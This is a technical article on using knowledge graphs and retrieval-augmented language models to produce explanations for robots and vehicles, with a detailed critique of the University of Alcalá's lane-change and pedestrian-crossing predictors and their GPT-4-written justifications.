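# Knowledge graphs and retrieval-augmented language models for explainable decisions in robots and vehicles

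## Knowledge graphs, language models and retrieval: the basic parts

Some robots and automated vehicles keep facts about their surroundings and tasks in a knowledge graph, where nodes represent things or categories and labelled links represent the relations between them. When someone asks a question or sets a task, a program looks up the relevant facts and adds them to the input of a language model, which generates an answer, plan or explanation as text. The advantage over using a language model alone is that people can read the stored facts and correct them without retraining anything. This doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the model's output can fail to reflect the correct facts in its input or can repeat outdated ones.

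### The terms

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (cup, on, table). Triples that share an entity connect, so a large set of them forms a network that a program can follow from fact to fact. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) call the term's definition contentious. They adopt an inclusive one, in which a knowledge graph is a graph of data that serves to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges.

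An ontology defines which classes and relations can exist in a knowledge graph and how they may combine. *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a small ontology that has top-level classes for objects, rooms, utilities, characteristics and meanings, and links each object to its uses. A program can use an ontology to derive facts that nobody entered. For example, if the ontology includes the rule that all capitals are cities, the program can infer from "Santiago is the capital of Chile" that Santiago is a city. It can also use the ontology to check the graph, for instance by listing every event that lacks a start date.

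Under the open-world assumption, a link missing from a knowledge graph is treated as unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it is treated as false. Hogan and colleagues illustrate the difference with flights between two Chilean cities, but it matters more for robots and vehicles, because a corridor with no recorded obstacle may still contain one.

A scene graph is a knowledge graph of the robot's or vehicle's current surroundings, which software builds from sensor data. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin et al., 2025) uses a layered version: objects at the bottom, then small reachable places about a metre across, then rooms or outdoor regions. Links between layers represent containment, and links within a layer represent relations such as "on top of" or "the robot can drive from here to there". Perception errors can carry over into the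 graph. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey et al., 2026) compares its automatically built graphs with a house simulator's own records. The graphs contained about half of the object types in view, and about a third of the types they listed were not in view. They included toilets in 96% of the frames that showed one, and drawers and shelves in 2%.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

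P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A language model stores what it learns from its training text implicitly in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it contains no list of facts that someone could inspect and correct. The process that produces true sentences also produces hallucinations, which are statements not supported by the model's input or by facts about the world.

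Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means looking up relevant material when a question arrives and putting it in the model's input. Usually, software converts the question and every stored passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Graph retrieval is RAG in which the material comes from a knowledge graph. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)*, use a medical question to show why the links in a graph help: which drugs treat epithelioid sarcoma and also affect the product of the gene EZH2? A search for similar text ignores these links. A graph search follows them from the disease to drugs and from the gene product to drugs, then keeps the drugs found both ways.

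Knowledge graphs and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) have separate histories. Engineers wrote ontologies and rules for robots and cars by hand before they used language models. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes KnowRob, a knowledge system for robot assistants, and an IEEE working group's ontology of shared robotics concepts. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025) describes the OpenRobots Ontology, which works with triples. For driving, *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) lists, among others, an ontology of intersections that a program uses to work out who has the right of way. RAG came from question answering over text, where *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez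 and colleagues, 2020) joined a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Graph versions of RAG drew wide attention from 2024, when *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG. Robotics researchers also took up the idea. *FRAME* (2026) describes EmbodiedRAG, which retrieves parts of a continuously updated scene graph for a language model that plans a robot's tasks.

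### A delivery robot, step by step

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building and its knowledge graph holds eight triples.

| Triple | Origin of the fact |
|---|---|
| (parcel 7, is for, Dr Okafor) | scan of the label |
| (Dr Okafor, works in, room 214) | staff directory |
| (room 214, is on, floor 2) | building plan |
| (lift A, serves, floor 2) | building plan |
| (lift B, serves, floor 2) | building plan |
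| (lift A, has status, out of service) | lift controller |
| (lift B, has status, working) | lift controller |
| (charging dock, is on, floor 1) | building plan |

The ontology defines the classes Parcel, Person, Room, Floor and Lift, and specifies that "is for" links a parcel to a person and "serves" links a lift to a floor. A program can therefore infer that parcel 7 belongs to the class Parcel, although no row of the table records this.

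A colleague asks, "Which lift should the robot take with the package for Dr Okafor?" The software begins by matching the words of the question to the graph. "Dr Okafor" exactly matches a node, and "lift" matches a class, but "package" matches nothing because the graph uses "parcel". Han and colleagues describe the same problem with "doctor" and "physician", which a matcher that compares spellings treats as unrelated. A matcher that compares learned vectors would probably link "package" to "parcel", but it can confuse names that merely look alike, such as "President of" and "Resident of", and might also confuse lift A with lift B.

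The question also leaves most of the needed relations unspoken. Nobody mentioned rooms, floors or lift status. A template that an engineer wrote in advance can supply them, or a language model that has the ontology in its input can. Either way the result is a query, a pattern in which question marks stand for unknowns:

```
(?parcel, is for, Dr Okafor)
(Dr Okafor, works in, ?room)
(?room, is on, ?floor)
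(?lift, serves, ?floor)
(?lift, has status, ?status)
```

The database looks for every way to fill in the unknowns so that all five lines match stored triples. It finds two. Both include parcel 7, room 214 and floor 2, but one has lift A, which is out of service, and the other has lift B, which is working. Together they use seven of the eight triples. The query returns those seven as a subgraph and omits the eighth, which is about the charging dock.

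A short program then turns the subgraph into sentences and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives:

```
Use only these facts.
Parcel 7 is for Dr Okafor. Dr Okafor works in room 214.
Room 214 is on floor 2. Lift A serves floor 2.
Lift B serves floor 2. Lift A is out of service.
Lift B is working.
Which lift should the robot take with the package
for Dr Okafor?
```

The model generates the answer "Lift B. Dr Okafor works on floor 2, and lift A is out of service." A reader can trace each part of that answer to a row of the table.

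Instead of matching a precise pattern, the software could have started at Dr Okafor and collected everything within a fixed number of links. This approach needs no knowledge of the relations, but the right distance is hard to choose. The lift statuses are four links away, and in a real building, four links from one employee might include half the staff. Han and colleagues call this the core difficulty of expanding outwards, since the neighbourhood grows exponentially and much of it is irrelevant. Many methods therefore prune the neighbourhood as they expand it.

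### Ways of giving a graph to a model

The simplest way to give a language model a graph is to write the triples out as text, as above, and this works with any model. For a large graph, however, the text can be too long. Ray and colleagues built a scene graph of an outdoor area about a kilometre across, with 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions. The full text came to roughly seventeen million tokens, more than the language models of the time could take in. Text also puts the triples in an order, although the graph has none. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review attempts to find better orders and encodings and report mostly modest gains.

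A graph can also be given to a language model as learned vectors instead of text. A graph neural network, which updates each node's vector from those of its neighbours, encodes the graph, and the vectors enter the language model alongside the words of the question. These vectors are closely related to knowledge graph embeddings, which give every node and relation its own vector. Garg and colleagues compared vectors with text on the same scene graphs. In their benchmark, a simulated robot walks through two to seven rooms and then answers multiple-choice questions with a blank image, so that every fact about the walk has to come from memory. They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its contribution, in which the model got no memory. It scored 64.8%, where guessing gives 33%. With the graph as text, the score rose to 75.9%. The common vector method, which averages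 all the nodes into one vector and lets the model consult individual nodes only after its last layer, scored 65.9%, which is within noise of the score without memory. Using one vector per node worked better on questions about the route, such as how many rooms the robot had visited, with a gain of 8.3 points, but text gained 30.1 points on the same questions. These results come from one seven-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, so they aren't conclusive, but they give a designer good reason to try text first. Text is also easier to audit, since a person can read exactly what the model received.

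Summaries help with questions that no single fact can answer. In GraphRAG, described by Edge and colleagues, a language model builds a graph by extracting entities and relations from a collection of documents, piece by piece. An algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, and the language model summarizes each one, using the summaries of smaller communities to summarize the larger ones that contain them. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries, scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, discards those that score zero and combines the rest. On broad questions over about a million tokens of text, a language model rated the answers more comprehensive and more diverse than those from ordinary vector retrieval.

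For the delivery robot, a summary might read "Floor 2 has two lifts, one of them out of service". This would help someone who asks how the building is running today, but it would need rewriting every time a lift broke down. Wang and colleagues cite 281 minutes for indexing one million tokens with GPT-4, and note that most systems work from static snapshots because indexing is so slow. A static snapshot is good enough for a company's archive, but usually not for a moving robot.

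The remaining way is to let the model query the graph as a tool. Ray and colleagues store the scene graph in a database and describe its ontology and the query language Cypher in the model's prompt. When the model writes a query, generation pauses, the database runs the query, and the software appends the result to the text before the model continues. The model can repair a failed query or send a follow-up, up to a fixed number of rounds. For "the bags in the courtyard", one Cypher expression goes from objects through places to regions, a hierarchy that few users would guess. In both following instructions and answering questions about the scene, this method used fewer tokens and succeeded more often than putting the whole graph in the prompt or having the model write code against a general programming interface.

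### Who decides

A symbolic reasoner is a program that derives results through explicit rules, queries or calculations whose steps a person can inspect. Systems that combine a symbolic reasoner with a language model divide the work between them in three main ways. This division matters more for the explanation than the graph's format does.

In the most conservative arrangement, the symbolic part makes the decision and the language model only puts it into words. The delivery robot's software might contain one rule, which is to take a lift that serves the destination floor and has the status "working". The rule selects lift B, and the model writes a sentence giving that result and the triples behind it. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) uses symbolic reasoning of this kind, with rules in the logic language Prolog that compare every pair of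 a robot's stored plans, quality by quality. The same facts produce the same decision each time, and a person can find the rule responsible. The drawback is rigidity. Manas and Paschke (2025), in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, find that rule-based driving ontologies do well in structured settings such as intersections but struggle with situations their designers did not foresee.

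In other systems, the model writes the queries and a symbolic program does the computation. To find how many working lifts serve Dr Okafor's floor, the model writes a query and the database counts the lifts. Ray and colleagues give this division of work as a reason for their design, since language models are poorly suited to questions like "which bag is closest to the robot?", while a database can simply calculate the distance. For instructions, their model writes only the goal, in the planning notation PDDL, and a separate planner works out the steps. The weak point is then the query. If the model omits the condition on status, the database will count two lifts, including any that are out of service.

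The model can also decide while the symbolic part checks. For example, if the model proposes taking lift A, a rule that forbids entering a lift whose status is not "working" can reject the proposal, and the model tries again. Khan, Sun and Huang (2026), in *LLMs+Graphs*, list refining and validating a model's output among the main uses of knowledge graphs. Wang and colleagues describe loops that extract the factual claims from a draft answer, compare them with a trusted graph and have the model revise. This arrangement keeps the model's flexibility in situations that no rule covers, but the check cannot catch mistakes there, and approval means only that a decision broke no written rule.

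### Four ways to go wrong

The first failure is that the software doesn't retrieve a fact the model needs. Suppose it collects everything within three links of Dr Okafor, which includes both lifts but not their statuses, which are one link further away. The prompt then lists two lifts that serve floor 2 and gives no reason to prefer either, and the model answers "Lift A". Every sentence in the prompt is true, and the graph contains the fact that would have prevented the mistake. A better reply would be that there is no information on whether the lifts work, which amounts to making the open-world assumption, but nothing in the prompt requires the model to reply that way.

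A stale fact is one that was true when recorded but no longer is. For example, if lift B breaks down at noon and the lift controller's message never reaches the graph, the model will still answer "Lift B", with reasons that match the graph, and the robot will wait in front of a broken lift. A checker that compares the answer with the same graph will not detect the error.

An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how closely a retrieval-augmented model's answers follow its source, even when the source is out of date. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018 and asked their system who held each one. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders using a 2018 copy, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders using the 2016 copy. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage, since replacing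 the index updates the system without retraining, but the result also shows how inaccurate the answers can become if nobody replaces it. To guard against outdated evidence, *Embodied RAG++* (2026) checks what it retrieves against the robots' current state before assigning a robot to an object.

An unsupported addition is a detail that the model supplies but the retrieved facts do not. "Take lift B, because lift A is out of service for its annual inspection" sounds better informed than the original answer, but the table doesn't mention an inspection. The detail is a hallucination if no inspection is under way and true by luck if one is, and a reader cannot tell which. Models do sometimes add correct information. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. Comparing the answer with the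 graph can show that the inspection is unsupported but, under the open-world assumption, not that it is false.

The last failure is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't name what actually produced the decision. Suppose the building manager set the route planner to always send robots to lift B because lift A has a narrow door. Someone asks why the planner picked lift B, and a language model with the seven triples in its prompt, but no access to the planner's settings, replies that lift A is out of service. The relevant fact was retrieved and is current, and the model added nothing to it. But the robot would have taken lift B even if lift A had been running, so a technician who repairs lift A to shorten queues will find that robots still use lift B. Rerunning the planner with lift A's status set to "working" would show that the explanation is unfaithful,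 and similar changes to retrieved facts can test whether a language model's own answers depend on them.

The reply about lift A is an after-the-fact explanation because a component that did not make the decision wrote it afterwards. Such explanations can still be faithful. If the planner passes on a log showing that the manager's setting determined the choice, the model only has to put that into words, and the technician learns about the door.

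## Predicting lane changes and pedestrian crossings at the University of Alcalá

A research group at the University of Alcalá builds driving software that predicts whether a nearby car will change lane or a pedestrian will step into the road, early enough for an automated vehicle to react. One component makes the prediction, and a language model justifies it afterwards. *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2023) predicted lane changes with a knowledge graph and no language model. *RAG-based Explainable Prediction of Road Users Behaviors for Automated Driving* (Manzour Hussien, Melo and colleagues, 2024) kept that predictor, added one for pedestrians, and used GPT-4 to justify the finished predictions in English.

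### From measurements to triples

The lane-change predictor was trained on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that a drone recorded over German motorways. For each target vehicle, the software takes seven numbers: its sideways velocity, its sideways acceleration, and its time to collision with five neighbours (the vehicle ahead, and those ahead and behind in the lane on either side). It then converts each number into a category described in words. *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2025) gives the bands for time to collision. Under four seconds is high risk, four to ten seconds is medium, and anything longer is low. Negative values, which mean that the vehicles are drawing apart, are also low risk. The bands make the input readable but lose some detail, since a car 4.1 seconds from a collision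 falls into the same category as one 9.9 seconds away.

The categories become nodes in a graph. One car in one video frame yields triples such as these:

```
(vehicle, HAS_CHILD, 741)
(741, LATERAL_ACCELERATION_IS, zeroAcceleration)
(741, TTC_WITH_PRECEDING_VEHICLE_IS, mediumRiskPreceding)
(741, TTC_WITH_LEFT_FOLLOWING_VEHICLE_IS, highRiskLeftFollowing)
(741, INTENTION_IS, LK)
```

The number 741 identifies the car, TTC is time to collision, and LK stands for lane keeping. The other two intentions are left lane change (LLC) and right lane change (RLC). Each intention is taken from what the driver went on to do in the recording. The car gets a new number in every frame, so the graph doesn't connect one moment with the next, and the predictor works from a single frame. The training graph has 351,736 triples from the first 48 recordings in highD, and the last 12 recordings were used for testing.

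For pedestrians, neural networks and geometric estimates extract five features from video: the person's action, their distance from the kerb, their distance from the vehicle, the direction their body faces, and whether they are looking at the vehicle. The pedestrian graph links each frame to the ones before and after it. A larger version adds if-then rules, such as one that connects running and facing left with crossing. A rule-mining program extracted 51 of these rules from the JAAD video dataset and 60 from PSI, another video dataset.

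### Scoring a triple with TransE

In a knowledge graph embedding, training sets the vectors of the nodes and relations so that a simple formula separates true triples from false ones. The lane-change predictor uses TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* in 2013. TransE treats a relation as a displacement. Starting at the subject's vector and adding the relation's vector should lead to a point close to the object's vector:

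score(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

The double bars stand for length, so the score is zero when the sum equals the object's vector and becomes more negative as the distance between them grows. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, car 741 is at (1, 2), the relation INTENTION_IS is (3, −1), lane keeping is at (4, 1) and a left lane change is at (0, 4). The car and relation vectors add up to (4, 1), the same as lane keeping, which therefore scores 0. The left lane change is 5 units away and scores −5.

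The real vectors have 100 numbers each. For each true triple, the training program makes five false ones by swapping in another subject or object, and adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher. The software library AmpliGraph then converts the scores into probabilities.

The predictor needs values for triples that are not facts about any particular car, such as (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC). The score for this triple measures how well high risk ahead goes with a left lane change, and the group uses it as the probability of one given the other. The method can therefore handle a new car, because the car's categories have vectors even though the car itself does not.

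ComplEx, another embedding method, multiplies vectors instead of adding them. Under the same training settings, it reached an F1 score of 12% three seconds before a lane change, compared with 93.60% for TransE. Guessing among the three manoeuvres would do better than 12%, which suggests that ComplEx scores were unsuited to this use. Manzour Hussien and colleagues don't explain the low score, and they used ComplEx successfully for the pedestrian graph.

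### Choosing the manoeuvre with Bayes' rule

The predictor combines the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this car will move left", and e is the evidence, the car's current categories. P(h) comes from the triple (vehicle, INTENTION_IS, LLC), in which "vehicle" is the generic parent of all the cars. To get P(e|h), the predictor multiplies one probability for each piece of evidence:

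P(e|h) = P(e₁|h) × … × P(eₙ|h)

This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the manoeuvre is fixed. The next table shows three pieces of evidence for one car, using invented numbers.

| | Left change | Lane keeping | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(h), before any evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Medium risk ahead, given h | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
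| Low risk behind on the left, given h | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moving straight, given h | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Product of the column | 0.0450 | 0.0324 | 0.0180 |

The left change has the largest product, so the predictor chooses it without needing P(e). The group computes P(e) by multiplying the overall probabilities of the three pieces of evidence, which in this example are 0.22, 0.66 and 0.74, giving 0.107. Dividing each product by 0.107 turns the bottom row into 0.42, 0.30 and 0.17. The value for the left change is still 1.39 times the value for lane keeping, because dividing all three products by the same positive number doesn't change their order or ratios.

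The three values add up to 0.89 instead of 1 because evidence that depends on the manoeuvre is not independent overall, so they should not be read directly as probabilities. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 47%, 34% and 19%.

Changing one piece of evidence can change the prediction. If the risk behind on the left is high instead of low, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.15, the products become 0.0010, 0.0081 and 0.0045, and lane keeping becomes the most likely prediction. Manzour Hussien and colleagues show a similar change in a real highD scene. Six seconds before a car crossed the lane marking, the vehicle behind on the left was a high risk and the prediction was lane keeping. Two seconds later, that risk was low, the risk ahead was still medium, and the prediction was a left lane change.

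A reader can see how much each factor contributes to such a decision. In the table, medium risk ahead favours the left change over lane keeping by 5 to 1, and the clear lane behind favours it by 1.5 to 1. Lane keeping starts with a 3 to 1 advantage, and moving straight favours it by a further 1.8 to 1. Combined, these ratios favour the left change by 1.39 to 1. This calculation is a faithful explanation of the decision, and a short template could print it without a language model. It remains unclear why the learned vectors produce 0.50 for one table entry and 0.10 for another.

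The independence assumption also distorts the result. A car that drifts left is usually accelerating left too, so the second sign adds little evidence. If each sign were 20 times as common before a left change as in lane keeping, the predictor would multiply the ratios and treat the pair as 400 times as common. The group's later work returns to this weakness.

### How well the predictors did

F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of a given outcome that were right) with recall (the share of actual cases the predictor found). For lane changes, the group averaged F1 over the three manoeuvres and compared its predictor with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

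| Time before the car crosses the marking | Graph and Bayes' rule | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 97.95% | 97.20% |
| 3 seconds | 93.60% | 91.76% |
| 4 seconds | 66.52% | 59.61% |

At one second, the tree and the graph score almost the same. The tree's published average is 98.88%, but its three class scores average 97.88%, against 97.86% for the graph. In other papers, a boosted decision tree model reached 95.19% and a transformer model 91.76% at two seconds, although the transformer model led at half a second with 99.18% against 97.72%. These figures come from the original publications, so the test samples may differ.

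The tree is the more informative comparison, because a person can follow its questions as easily as the Bayes factors. The graph's advantage over it is under two points until the four-second mark. The evaluation also lacks an obvious baseline, a program that counts how often each category precedes each manoeuvre in highD and puts those frequencies into Bayes' rule, with no graph or vectors. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much the knowledge graph contributes.

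The average at four seconds combines uneven results. The predictor still recognized 96.96% of the cars that kept their lane, but only 46% of the left lane changes and 42% of the right ones. When it did predict a change, it was right about nine times in ten, so its typical mistake at that range is to miss a lane change.

The second task was to predict whether a pedestrian would cross within the next 30 frames. On the JAAD dataset, the graph with rules reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two neural networks, PCPA and C3D. Its accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct, was 0.83, slightly below their 0.85 and 0.84.

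The published figures partly explain that odd combination. C3D had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.57, so for every 100 people who crossed, it missed 25 and raised about 57 false alarms, making 82 mistakes. Mistakes were 16% of all its cases, so about 20% of the people in its test must have crossed. The Alcalá predictor made 26 mistakes per 100 crossers and had an error rate of 17%, so about 65% of the people in its test crossed. The two tests seem to have had quite different proportions of crossers, and F1 depends heavily on that proportion. With 65% crossers, a program that always answered "will cross" would have an F1 of about 0.79, higher than either neural network.

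The large margin over the neural networks is therefore weak evidence. A decision tree and a rule-based predictor that the group ran itself are better baselines. Their F1 scores were 0.78 and 0.75, and the graph beat both on JAAD. On PSI, the graph's F1 was 0.84 and its accuracy 0.72. By the same arithmetic, crossers make up about three quarters of that test, so always answering "will cross" would give roughly 0.86 and 0.75, and the graph shows no gain over that constant answer.

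### What GPT-4 receives

GPT-4 explains the manoeuvre after the predictor has finished. The software appends the predicted manoeuvre to the car's categories and uses the resulting list as a query. In one example the list contains leftward acceleration, leftward motion, low risk from all five neighbours, and "leftLaneChange". Vector retrieval then finds the most similar stored samples, each of which is the set of triples for one car in one frame. GPT-4 receives the query, the retrieved samples and an instruction to justify the manoeuvre in at most 75 words, using the most similar graph.

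For pedestrians, the store contains ready-made sentences instead of triples. Each sentence gives a person's categories as the reason for crossing or not crossing. The prompt allows three sentences and forbids conditional words such as "may".

Vector retrieval ignores links, so it makes little use of the graph's structure. It finds other cars in similar situations, which can serve as precedents but played no direct part in this prediction. The Bayes factors did play a direct part, but the predictor does not pass them to GPT-4. GPT-4 has the inputs and the prediction and must supply the connection itself, so its text is an after-the-fact explanation.

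Under this arrangement, GPT-4 also justifies wrong predictions as readily as right ones. The predictor misses 54% of left lane changes four seconds ahead, nearly always by predicting lane keeping. In those cases the query is about why the car is staying in its lane, and the similar samples retrieved probably show cars that stayed. The prompt does not indicate when a prediction was close. With "may" also banned, a person reading a confident paragraph about a pedestrian cannot tell a 51% prediction from a 99% one.

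### Checking the sample explanations

The 2024 paper prints four explanations beside their inputs, which makes it possible to check them line by line.

For the highD car described above, the inputs six seconds before the crossing were straight motion, no sideways acceleration, medium risk ahead, high risk behind on the left, and low risk from the other three neighbours. The prediction was lane keeping. GPT-4's text correctly gives the high risk behind on the left as a reason not to move left. It then presents the medium risk ahead as "disfavoring a right lane change". This does not follow, because a slow vehicle ahead is a reason to leave the lane in either direction, and both neighbours on the right were low risk. By the explanation's own logic, moving right would have been the safest choice, yet it concludes that staying in the lane was. Some combination of the prior probability of a right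 change and the car's straight motion actually counted against it. "Safest" is also the wrong word, since the predictor estimates what a driver is likely to do and does not rate safety.

Two seconds later, the system predicted a left lane change. The explanation cites the medium risk ahead and the lower risk in the left lane. Both are in the inputs, but the right lane was also low risk, so the explanation gives no reason for predicting left rather than right.

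The pedestrian in the third sample was looking at the vehicle, facing left, running, near the kerb and far from the vehicle. The system predicted that this person would cross. According to GPT-4's text, the distance means that the pedestrians "have assessed that there is enough distance" to cross safely. The system recorded distance and gaze but not whether the person had assessed the distance, and a distracted person running after a bus could produce the same readings. The text also suggests "urgency or confidence", which the inputs don't include either.

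The omission in this sample is more serious than the additions. Two of the mined rules applied to this pedestrian, one about facing left and moving fast and the other about being near the kerb, but the explanation never mentions the kerb. A reader would get an invented account of the pedestrian's state of mind and miss one of the two rules the system had flagged.

The last sample explanation, for a person who was not expected to cross, is mostly sound. It gives a reasonable inference from the person's position and direction, that they are walking along the pavement. Manzour Hussien and colleagues say the text also uses the distance to the vehicle, but the printed version mentions only the distance to the kerb.

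The researchers call the lane-change explanations clear, reasonable and precise, but they did not score them. They did not change inputs to see whether the texts changed, have raters compare the texts with the inputs, or show the texts to passengers or drivers. Four published examples cannot establish an error rate, but clear faults in two of them are a poor sign, since the examples were picked for publication.

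### Near-crashes

Motorway traffic in highD is orderly, so the dataset contains few emergencies for a predictor to learn from. For their January 2025 study, Manzour and colleagues watched videos of real accidents and rebuilt similar scenes in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The resulting dataset, CRASH, contains 25 left and 25 right lane changes that end in a collision or nearly do. They also increased the number of inputs from seven to twelve. The new ones include the car's lane, its position within the lane, and its time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead measured in seconds.

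They trained one predictor on both datasets and another on highD alone, and tested both on the risky scenes.

| Time before the lane change | Trained on highD and CRASH | Trained on highD only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 seconds | 99.3% | 89.3% |
| 1–2 seconds | 91.9% | 36.1% |
| 2–3 seconds | 91.5% | 30.6% |
| 3–4 seconds | 81.8% | 21.9% |
| All four seconds | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The right-hand column shows what happens when stored knowledge doesn't fit the situation. The highD facts were accurate, but the predictor still made errors using them when drivers behaved in ways the dataset doesn't cover. This resembles the problem of stale facts, except that updating the graph wouldn't help unless someone knew which scenes were missing. The results in the left-hand column are encouraging, but they come from only 50 scenes, all simulated by the same group, and the paper doesn't explain how it divided them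 between training and testing. The combined predictor was also slightly worse at ordinary lane changes, scoring 90.0% at three seconds compared with 93.6% for the first version.

On ordinary highD traffic, a rival system that fine-tunes a language model to make the prediction and explain it step by step did better, averaging 97.1% over the four seconds against 90.0%. Manzour and colleagues respond that nobody can trace how such a model gets from its inputs to its prediction, whereas a person can compare the probabilities in theirs. In one example, this comparison shows that high risk ahead was the main reason for predicting a left change, while moving straight was evidence against it. This is a good argument for the predictor but not for the explanations, because GPT-4 again received only the categories and the prediction. Manzour and colleagues expect retrieval to keep GPT-4's text tied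 to verifiable facts, but the 2024 samples had retrieval too.

The researchers demonstrated the language model on a frame from a real accident video. The predictor anticipated the lane change three seconds ahead, and GPT-4 justified the prediction. The video ended in a collision, since the car that was filming had no such system. This one example, again without a score, is the study's only evidence on explanations.

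### From predicting to braking

The same study connected the predictor to a simulated car. Without the predictor, the car followed a standard formula for keeping its distance, reacted to the other vehicle only once it had cut in, and crashed. With it, the car slowed early and avoided the collision.

In June 2025 the group moved to physical vehicles. *Real-World Deployment of a Lane Change Prediction Architecture* (Manzour, Elias and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested with a golf cart as the target vehicle and a scaled-down car as the automated one. The group computed the prediction for every possible combination of categories beforehand and stored the results in a table. A small on-board computer looked up the matching row about 15 times a second instead of running the embedding live. The system contained no language model and produced no explanations.

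An underrated benefit of word categories is that a program could search every row of the table for absurd predictions before the car moves. The twelve inputs listed in the January paper give at most 885,735 rows. The same exhaustive search is impossible for a neural network that takes continuous numbers.

The system measured only two of its twelve inputs during the drive, the time to collision and the time headway between the cart and the vehicle in front of it. The other ten were fixed, including that the cart was moving straight and that the left lane was free and attractive. The two measured inputs have three categories each, so only nine situations were possible. The cart also measured its own distance to the vehicle ahead and sent the result by radio, which ordinary cars don't do. When the vehicle ahead of the cart braked, the automated car predicted the lane change about four seconds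 in advance and stopped, and the cart merged smoothly. In the comparison run, the automated car held its speed and the cart had to brake hard. The test shows that the components work together in real time, but it provides little evidence about how well the system predicts, since a rule to brake when the cart gets close to the vehicle ahead would have behaved in much the same way under these conditions.

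It also didn't measure false alarms, which matter when the response is to stop. In the 2024 highD results, about 3% of the cars that kept their lane were wrongly predicted to change lanes. Most cars on a real motorway are keeping their lane, so that rate could produce many false alarms.

A more recent simulation allows a gentler response. In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) treat the target vehicle as if it were already in the lane it is expected to enter. They give each lane a risk score, the sum of 1/TTC (time to collision) over the relevant vehicles in it, and the automated car chooses the lane with the lowest score. For example, it would choose a lane with one vehicle at a TTC of 5 seconds, which scores 0.20, over a lane with two vehicles at 4 and 10 seconds, which scores 0.35.

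Without prediction, the car began braking 0.97 seconds before the collision. With prediction, it reacted about 3.5 seconds before the collision would have happened and avoided it. Peak braking fell from 6.4 to 4.4 metres per second squared when the car could only slow down, and to 0.6 when it could change lane. The paper reports one of the three runs for each set-up, and the lane change took place on a three-lane road while the other runs used two-lane roads. This system has no language model either. It makes its choice by calculating a sum that anyone can check, but the predictor's mistakes carry over into that choice.

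### Causal chains in place of a language model

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drop the written justification in the group's most thorough work on explanation, *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*. They begin by criticizing their earlier method, which gave the predictor the categories as a flat list. Time to collision, for example, depends on the gap between two vehicles and their relative speed. A predictor that treats all three as separate inputs can show that time to collision mattered, but not whether it was the original cause of the manoeuvre or only passed on the effect of a speed difference.

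Their new model learns a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects among 47 driving variables and the manoeuvre. Experts first block arrows that make no sense, such as one from the future manoeuvre back to the present traffic. They consulted a language model on some of these decisions, such as whether rush hour causes dense traffic or the reverse, but made the final decisions themselves. Here the language model advises the designers long before any car is on the road, so they have a chance to notice its mistakes.

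An explanation starts at the predicted manoeuvre and works backwards. For each variable with an arrow into it, the program computes a lift:

lift = P(effect | do(cause)) − P(effect)

The "do" means that the program sets the cause to its present value inside the model and recomputes the probability of the effect, instead of looking at cases where the two occur together. For example, if a left change has a baseline probability of 0.24, which rises to 0.43 when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead is critical, the lift is 0.19. The program then looks for the cause of the critical time to collision. If the probability of that state rises from 0.18 to 0.62 when the target vehicle is much faster than the one ahead, the lift is 0.44. The explanation is that the target vehicle is much faster than the one ahead, which makes the time to collision critical, which leads to a left change.

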